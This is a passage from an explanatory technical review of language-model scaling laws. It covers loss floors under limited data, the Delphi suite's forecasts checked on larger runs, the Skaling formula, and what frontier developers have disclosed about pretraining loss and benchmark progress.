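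Their experiments also correct an earlier comparison with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 on the same text and seemed to learn more from it. With strong weight decay it reached 3.48, so most of its advantage had come from being compared with a poorly tuned competitor. Xu and colleagues still found a small benefit from hiding random tokens during ordinary training, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317.

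### The share of the text and the share of the method

The critical model size depends mostly on the method, since better weight decay removed it at sizes where the standard method already did worse. The height of the effective floor depends partly on the method and partly on the data. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and fitted a power law plus a floor to each method's lowest loss as the amount of text grew. The three methods had nearly the same exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors (1.89 to 1.96 nats).

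If the floor is about 1.9, the standard method's limit of 3.75 is 1.85 nats above it. Better methods removed 0.58 nats of that gap, or nearly a third. The shortage of text accounts for at most the other 1.27 nats, because a still better method might remove more. The order of the repeats also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole text each time, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same model and token counts.

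The rate at which the limit falls with more text hardly changed with the method, so it looks more like a property of the text. With an exponent of 0.235, halving the distance to the floor takes about 19 times as much unique text. A better method lowers the curve as much as multiplying the amount of text by a constant would, without changing the slope. The 5.17-fold gain is still large, since the supply of web text would take 56 years to grow that much at 3% a year. But each fit uses only four dataset sizes, all tiny by current standards, so the claim that the slope stays the same is tentative.

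### A data limit that looks like the end of learning

A plot of loss against compute doesn't show how much of the text was new. The table again uses Bryant and Liu's constants and the best model size at each compute budget, first with unlimited fresh text and then with a billion unique tokens.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with fresh text | Loss with 1 billion unique tokens | Epochs in the second case |
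|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 2 |
| 10^19 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 6 |
| 10^20 | 2.77 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 10^21 | 2.52 | 3.01 | about 240 |
| 10^22 | 2.38 | 3.00 | about 2,400 |

Fitting a power law plus a floor to the third column would put the floor at 3.00, which could be mistaken for the entropy of the text. The fit would look excellent, but 3.00 would overestimate the entropy by almost 0.9 nats, since E is 2.114 in both columns.

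In the third column, the loss in excess of 3.00 nats falls with an exponent that rises from about 0.5 to 0.9. Compute-optimal ladders with enough fresh text usually give 0.15 to 0.18. A high floor together with an exponent near 1 suggests that the loss is approaching a limit set by some resource that has stopped growing, as expected in the variance-limited regime.

In practice the supply of text keeps growing slowly, which would turn the plateau into a break. If text grows by 3% while compute grows fourfold, U grows as C^0.021. With the exponent of 0.235 from Kim and colleagues, the distance to the floor would then shrink as C^(-0.005), and halving it would take about 10^60 times as much compute. Progress after the break would have to come from better methods or other kinds of data. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding program code to scarce English text could double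 the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on English.

Training again with less text would show whether a particular plateau comes from the entropy of the text or from a shortage of it. Removing half the unique tokens should barely change the loss in the first case and should raise it in the second. In the example with a billion tokens, halving the text raises the effective floor from 3.00 to 3.17 nats, a difference large enough to detect even with a noisy ladder.

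## Forecasts checked on larger runs: the Delphi suite

A curve can closely fit a series of smaller training runs and still mispredict the loss of larger models. The direct way to test it is to train a larger model. Porian and colleagues tested their curve at only three times the largest budget they had fitted, and Luo and colleagues at twice. Delphi, a public suite of language models from 2026, includes a run at 333 times the largest budget used to fit its curve.

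### Why distance tests a curve better than fit does

R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the losses that a formula explains. Losses across a ladder differ by whole nats, so a formula can be wrong by several hundredths of a nat at the edges and still explain nearly all the variation. In *Skaling*, Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.992 on unseen runs within one grid of models, but its predictions for three larger runs were off by 5.2% on average.

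Such errors are easier to detect when the forecast is for a much larger run. If the fitted exponent is wrong by δ, the forecast of the reducible loss at r times the compute is wrong by a factor of r^δ, so the error grows with the logarithm of r, as Zhao and Ren point out. If δ is 0.01 and the reducible loss is 0.3 nats, the forecast is off by 0.003 nats at 3 times the compute and by 0.018 nats at 333 times. The first error is barely above the measurement error of 0.002 nats that Porian and colleagues reported, while the second is nine times that.

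A run much larger than those used for the fit also tests the fit's assumptions, such as whether the rule for setting the learning rate still works at that size. If researchers publish their forecast before the run finishes, they can't choose a formula afterward to match the result.

### The suite and Marin's forecast

Will Held and the Marin community, a group that trains language models in public, built Delphi, a suite of smaller training runs for fitting a forecast and larger ones for testing it. The 81 smaller runs used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, with models of several sizes at each compute budget. The seven larger runs were three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The runs in each group of three differed only in random seed. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter.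 Marin released the runs used to fit its forecast, which OpenAI did not do for its forecast of GPT-4's loss.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* sets out the recipe that all the models share. The optimizer keeps each weight matrix at its original overall size, so the weight decay needs no tuning. A formula sets the learning rate for each run and includes a factor of (2.5 billion/D)^0.3, which alone lowers the rate about fivefold for the largest run. This matters because settings that suit one scale but not another can bend a loss curve, as the 2020 models showed.

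Marin's forecast runs along compute alone. The recipe turns a budget into a model size, a token count and a set of training settings, so the law fitted to the smaller models only has to give the loss for each budget. Marin registered the forecast for the largest run in advance, and it was within 0.2% of the final loss. (Marin also describes the forecast as using 300 times less compute than the run itself, but that is the ratio to the largest of the 81 runs, which together must have used more.)

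A second step converts the forecast into scores on tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two steps as a power law from compute to bits per byte, which is loss per unit of text instead of per token, and then an S-shaped curve from bits per byte to accuracy. When enough of the models were left out of the fit, the power law became inaccurate, but the S-shaped curve still fitted well. A good forecast at 333 times the compute therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast from a fit to fewer models.

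### Five forecasts of the same seven runs

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, compared several ways of predicting the seven larger runs from the 81 smaller ones. They measured loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. One method was TabPFN, a network already trained on artificial tables of numbers. Li and Liu gave it a table of the small runs' settings and losses and used it to predict the losses for new rows. The most accurate version used TabPFN to predict only the error of a Hoffmann-type formula fitted to the same runs. Another method, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

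The last column of the table converts each error into the factor by which a developer would misjudge the compute needed for a given loss. The conversion uses Hoffmann's constants at 10^22 FLOPs and is only a rough guide, because Delphi uses different text.

| Forecast | Average error (nats) | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN correcting a Hoffmann-type fit | 0.009 | 1.1 times |
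| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 | 1.3 times |
| TabPFN without the formula | 0.053 | about 2 times |
| XGBoost | 0.128 | 5 to 9 times |
| Hoffmann's formula | 0.149 | 6 to 14 times |

The ranking of the top two is uncertain. Li and Liu made their predictions after Marin had published the results, so they could compare variants of their method against known answers, which Marin could not do. Six of the seven runs are also at the two smaller budgets, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, where TabPFN's error was 0.005 and 0.006 nats. Its error at 10^23 was 0.032 nats.

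That jump more likely came from TabPFN extrapolating too far beyond the runs it was given than from the start of a bend. Marin's forecast for the same run was off by only 0.2%, or 0.004 to 0.006 nats on a loss between 2 and 3 nats.

If both error figures refer to the same loss, Marin's forecast was off by about 0.02 nats on average for the six nearer runs, about four times its error on the farthest run, at 10^23 FLOPs. An imperfect forecast curve can cross the true curve, as curves A and B crossed at 10^21 FLOPs, and a run near the crossing will match the forecast closely. Some of the accuracy on that farthest run may therefore be luck, so 0.02 nats is a safer estimate of the method's typical error.

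### A bend or a bad formula

Two of the forecasts made from the small runs came within 0.02 nats on average, which would not have happened if the curve had begun to bend above 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The error of 0.149 nats for Hoffmann's formula is therefore not evidence of a bend, although it is large enough to look like one.

TabPFN's success also suggests that the formula was already failing on the small runs. If TabPFN corrected the same fit that missed by 0.149 nats, its corrections must have averaged at least 0.14 nats. It could learn such corrections only from a pattern in the errors on the 81 runs. Plotting those errors against model size and token count might have exposed the problem before anyone trained a larger model.

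The trouble probably comes partly from the range of runs that the formula had to fit. One of the Delphi models at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Hoffmann's formula has to describe both unbalanced runs like this and balanced ones with the same five constants, whereas Marin needed only the loss that the recipe gives at each budget.

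*Skaling* tests this difference directly on 14 groups of runs from the Farseer grid. Each group had a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and the researchers held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. For ratios between 10 and 40, a power law plus a floor, fitted separately to each group, predicted the held-out runs with an average error of 0.8%. Hoffmann's formula had more constants and was fitted to more data, the remaining runs of all the groups at once, but its error was 3.5%.

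The search for the best constants may also have failed. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that very different versions of Hoffmann's formula fit Delphi's small runs about equally well. Li and Liu's result doesn't show whether the formula was bad or the search for its constants was, but either explanation is better than a bend in the loss curve.

### Which way the forecasts missed

If further improvement took more compute than the trend implied, large models would end with a higher loss than forecast. The published errors for Delphi are given without a plus or minus sign, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. The gap at 10^23 FLOPs was at most 0.2%.

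A later Marin run finished with a lower loss than forecast, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The forecast was 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a type of network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and was trained with 10^23 FLOPs. One run is little evidence, but a bend towards slower progress would have pushed the loss up.

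Marin's largest run, which trains a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters (23 billion active), has been harder to predict. Marin fitted L = 1.5 + AC^(-γ) to four smaller runs, fixing the floor of 1.5 in advance and fitting each stage of training separately. Over 14 checkpoints in the first 15% of the large run, the law was off by 0.058 nats on average. Li and Liu's registered TabPFN forecast was off by 0.022, but they had also given TabPFN five early losses from that run. Without those losses, TabPFN did worse than Marin's law, with an error of 0.079.

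These errors come from early in one run, when the loss depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule, so they provide little evidence about the final loss. On 24 September 2026 the public log marked the run as crashed at about 15% of training. Li and Liu forecast a final loss of 2.03 nats, with a 90% range from 1.85 to 2.46. That range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any answer to whether the curve bends.

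### The Skaling law

Because Hoffmann's formula simply adds its two penalties, extra tokens reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The researchers behind *Skaling* estimated from measured losses how the benefit of more tokens changes with model size. Larger models gained more from the same extra tokens than Hoffmann's formula allows. They therefore raised the sum of the two penalties to a power:

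L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They fitted this formula, which is the same as Hoffmann's when k = 1, to a grid of their own models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 9.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, and got k = 0.31. They then tested it on three models with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, trained with about 10^22 FLOPs, ten times the grid's maximum. They ran a similar test on seven large runs from the Farseer data.

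| Formula | Error on their runs near 10^22 FLOPs | Error on the largest Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| Farseer | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Skaling | 0.7% | 2.3% |

The improvement on their own runs is large but rests on three models, and it nearly disappears on the Farseer runs. The fitted k was also much closer to 1 (0.77 to 0.90) on the original Chinchilla measurements and on Farseer's runs on program code, where the new formula did about as well as Hoffmann's. So the interaction between model size and data seems to vary between sets of runs.

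The Skaling law gives no break on the compute-optimal frontier. Raising the sum of the penalties to a power doesn't change which model size makes it smallest, and at that size the sum falls as C^(-αβ/(α+β)), just as in Hoffmann's formula. The frontier is therefore

L(C) = E + cC^(-γ), with γ = kαβ/(α+β)

where c is a constant. For their own grid, α = 0.73 and β = 0.63, so γ is about 0.105, and the floor is 1.14. Hoffmann's formula fitted to the same runs has a γ of about 0.162 and a floor of 1.75. The two fits trade the floor against the exponent, as curves A and B do. Halving the reducible loss takes about 70 times as much compute in Hoffmann's version and more than 700 times in the other.

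The formula with the lower floor predicted the larger runs better, so Hoffmann's high floor looks like a product of the wrong formula in this case. This does not establish that 1.14 is the true floor. On the Farseer data, the same procedure gives a floor of 0.03 bits per character, which the researchers do not take as evidence that the loss can fall almost to zero. A smaller k and a lower floor have opposite effects on how the curve flattens, and none of their runs comes close enough to the floor to separate the two effects.

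### A ladder for particle physics

Hoffmann's formula has also made accurate forecasts for budgets far larger than those it was fitted to. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in an accelerator. They used the same loss function as language models, but with 210 classes of jet in place of tokens. They fitted the formula to 136 results with budgets from 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and then trained five larger models, the last with 113 times the largest fitted budget.

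| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 |

The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most. Three were too low and two were too high, and the errors did not drift in either direction as compute grew. But the five measured losses are all within 0.03 nats of each other, so predicting them to within 1% is not very demanding. Guessing 0.77 for every model would have given an average error of only about 1%, though it would have required some way to know that 0.77 was the right level.

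The extrapolation is also shorter in data than in compute. The small models trained on up to a billion jets, and each of the five large ones trained on 3 billion, in about 2.8 passes over the same collection. The differences among the five therefore come from model size alone. The fitted formula gives an optimal size of at most about 100,000 parameters for a corpus this large, while the smallest of the five has 16 million. The experiment therefore confirms the formula for oversized models but doesn't test the compute-optimal frontier.

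These predictions were accurate, but the loss floor remained unknown. Uslu and colleagues could set it anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 nats with almost no effect on the fit, so the largest model's loss is somewhere between 0.56 and 0.76 nats above the floor. They say that the loss did level off in earlier studies of jets, perhaps because those studies had about a tenth as much data.

### How large a break could go unnoticed

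Held-out runs can rule out some curves. With Hoffmann's constants, a straight line that continues the slope of the raw loss at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs would, by 10^23 FLOPs, be 0.15 nats below the curve that has a floor. An error of 0.02 nats is small enough to distinguish the two. An error that small can also narrow down the floor if a single power law holds throughout, because curves A and B, whose floors are 0.3 nats apart, differ by 0.08 nats at 333 times their upper meeting point.

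A break is easy to detect only if it comes early enough. The next table shows how much loss would be added to a run with 10^23 FLOPs if the exponent dropped sharply from 0.154 to 0.10 at a given budget, again using Hoffmann's constants.

| Budget at which the exponent drops (FLOPs) | Extra loss at 10^23 FLOPs (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^20 | 0.116 |
| 10^21 | 0.089 |
| 10^22 | 0.042 |
| 5 × 10^22 | 0.012 |

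The Delphi results make a break of this size unlikely below about 10^22 FLOPs. A break that began above roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOPs would add 0.02 nats or less to the loss, which is within the typical error of Marin's forecast, and only one run at 10^23 is available to check it. The suite therefore tests the curve only up to a budget somewhat below that of its largest model. A smaller change in the exponent could begin earlier and still go unnoticed.

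The forecasts also apply only to the recipe and data that produced them. If a developer changes the data or starts repeating text, the loss follows a different curve, and the original ladder can't be used to predict its shape.

The Delphi runs can't rule out a sharp break of any size beyond the largest run. Llama 3 405B used about 380 times the compute of Delphi's largest model, so a forecast from Delphi to that scale would be a slightly longer extrapolation than the one Marin tested. If the exponent dropped from 0.154 to 0.10 at exactly 10^23 FLOPs, the results of every Delphi run would be the same. At the scale of Llama 3 405B, the loss would be only 0.05 nats higher than forecast, but reaching the forecast loss would take about 25 times as much compute.

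## What is public about the loss of frontier models

The companies that train the largest models publish much less than Marin, usually a single plot or a few loss values on private text. But one of those plots shows a forecast that extrapolated about 30 times as far as Delphi's.

### GPT-4 and the plots that followed

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant floor to the losses of smaller models. These models were trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss lies on the fitted curve in the report's plot.

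That rules out a large early break. If the exponent had been 0.154 in the small runs and dropped to 0.10 immediately afterward, GPT-4 would have ended with 1.6 times the forecast reducible loss. If it had dropped only over the last factor of ten in compute, the reducible loss would have been about 13% above the forecast. That difference is hard to see on a plot, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for the forecast's error.

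The axes of OpenAI's loss plot for GPT-4 omit most of what a researcher would need to analyze the curve further. The horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the compute values to FLOPs. The vertical axis shows bits per word on code from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI also did not publish the fitted constants, so the plot supports its forecasting method but does not show the loss at which the fitted curve levels off.

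Other developers have published different parts of the evidence. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) shows that the losses of its 7- and 67-billion-parameter models, measured in bits per byte on a private validation set, were close to a curve extrapolated over about 1,000 times the compute. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes the ladder Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3 405B, but the forecast Meta checked on the large model was for the probability it assigned to correct answers on a science test, not its loss. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) plots the training loss over 15.5 trillion tokens. That curve has the limits of any single run, and it measures loss on the training text. Outsiders can rarely compare a very large run with its ladder, but they could for Microsoft AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, whose checkpoints Bu and colleagues predicted.

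### Two open models against an estimated floor

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can measure its loss. Scoring in bits per byte makes models with different tokenizers comparable. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) reported 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, against an extrapolated floor of 0.593. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Kimi's loss could fall by at most another 7%.

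The two losses are measured, but the floor is extrapolated, and any error in it produces an equal error in the gap. For web pages collected in August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, or from 18% below the central value to 5% above it. The table applies the same percentages to the floor of 0.593. The last column gives the factor by which the two models' compute would differ if they lay on one curve with an exponent of 0.154.

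| Floor (bits per byte) | Kimi above the floor | DeepSeek above the floor | Compute factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.487 | 0.151 | 0.195 | 5 |
| 0.593 | 0.045 | 0.089 | about 85 |
| 0.624 | 0.014 | 0.058 | about 11,000 |

Only the difference between the models, 0.044 bits per byte, is the same in every row. Kimi's loss on this kind of text could already be close to the floor, or it could still fall by a quarter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertain floor the most important limitation of their results.

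Overlap between training and test text is another problem. A model predicts a passage too well if it was trained on it, so most of the comparisons of public models use recent pages. DeepSeek's model is the newer of the two and has the higher loss, and a difference in training data could easily contribute to that gap.

In their main experiment, averaging the predictions of several models removed part of the reducible loss, because the models make different mistakes. The removable part shrinks slowly with model size, with exponents of 0.08 to 0.20, while the rest shrinks with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33. If both parts follow power laws, a single model's loss curve must flatten towards the slower power law as model size grows, as in the two-term fit on FineWeb. But at the sizes they could test, a single power law fitted the loss as well as the sum of two.

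### Why successive models do not trace one curve

A company changes the data, architecture and optimizer between successive models, so unlike the models in a scaling ladder, they do not share one recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures such changes by how much compute the new method saves in reaching the same loss.

Some changes reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which shifts the whole loss curve to the left without changing its exponent. When the study removed the activation functions, normalisation, position encodings and learning-rate schedule that researchers had adopted since 2017, the transformer's exponent hardly changed. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older type of network, the LSTM, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold.

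The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent of the scaling curve. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A developer who measures progress against an LSTM will therefore see the saving grow as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new, whereas measuring against the transformer would show no progress over the same period.

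A line drawn through successive models mixes both kinds of change with the effect of compute. Earlier estimates cited in the study have compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms becoming 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Suppose every recipe has an exponent of 0.154. The reducible loss of successive models would then fall with an apparent exponent of about 0.25, because each new model also benefits from better methods. If the improvements stopped, the line would bend from 0.25 to 0.154, although no recipe's scaling law had changed. (The 22,000-fold figure is disputed, and a correction cited in the same study would cut it by about a factor of ten.)

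Training data makes the comparison harder still. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured this with ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on any fixed text would favour models trained on similar text. Loss curves therefore measure gains from better data, the larger source of progress in this experiment, less reliably than gains from better models.

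Anthropic's statements about its own models support the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. That limit is only 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. On the compute-optimal frontier with Hoffmann's constants, increasing compute by that factor from Llama 3 405B's level would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats.

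The word "most" allows for larger models at the very top, as a reader pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the same post, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone took even less compute. However, the figure leaves out the compute used in experiments to find better algorithms, so a low figure doesn't show that the progress took little compute overall. McCandlish still calls compute an important basis for AI research.

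### The reported slow-down of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, as saying the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "there is no wall". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also rejected the idea of a wall but said the hill was getting steeper.

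Neither the reports nor the replies included loss measurements, so they don't show whether a disappointing model missed the loss predicted from its ladder or reached that loss but was less useful than people had hoped. The second case would not be a failure of the scaling law.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but did not publish the loss figures relevant to the dispute until November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post also proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures are log-perplexities (loss in nats per token) on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.876.

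Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards.

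If the measurements are comparable, the models after GPT-5.2 show that the floor for this code is below 0.76 nats. With only the models up to GPT-5.2, the flat stretch at about 0.9 nats could have looked like saturation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence against a plateau, though he would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOPs.

The missing FLOPs matter because a plot of loss against date can't show whether further progress took more compute. If loss follows a power law in compute C with exponent γ and floor E, it falls by γ(L - E) for each unit increase in ln C. Dividing the yearly drop in loss by that amount gives the growth in effective compute, which combines larger compute budgets with better methods. The table shows the results for the borrowed exponent of 0.154, using a loss of 0.9 for the slow stretch and 0.8 for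 the fast one.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Yearly growth, slow stretch | Yearly growth, fast stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 29-fold |

In every row, the slow stretch implies much slower compute growth than the 4.1-fold yearly increase among notable models. The fast stretch could be ordinary growth or an extraordinary jump, depending on the floor, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

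The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. This explanation fits the table's slow stretch well and requires no change in the scaling law. If it is right, the slow-down that the press described at OpenAI was real, but it came from difficulties in training larger models, not from a limit on what larger models can learn.

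The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045 nats, even if the predictions were just as good. That could hide a real improvement where the curve looks flat. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

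Ord has also pointed out that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which could exaggerate the later fall in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the losses of open models on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated. This finding weakens the objection, though it comes from other companies' models.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, and it also falls over time. The curve includes three unreleased models, and loss drops sharply at the last one, from November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. The horizontal axis shows dates here too.

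### Benchmark scores that rise while the loss stays the same

OpenAI's models kept getting better at tests while their loss stalled. Anthropic's post compares the loss of several OpenAI base models with their scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
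| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning after pretraining. They score 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss as one another, but score 130, 133 and 140.

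Ivanov tried to separate the two kinds of progress in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on a similar index, from the research group Epoch AI, using its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Steady benchmark gains are therefore not evidence that the loss curve is still straight.

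OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra and Denain work, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, which level off at a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves, with one constant for the ceiling and others for how quickly training approaches it. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while many others only changed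 how much compute it took to get near it. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the pretraining loss. The fitted ceiling also applies only to one recipe and one set of problems, and a model at its ceiling on easy problems may still learn much from harder ones.
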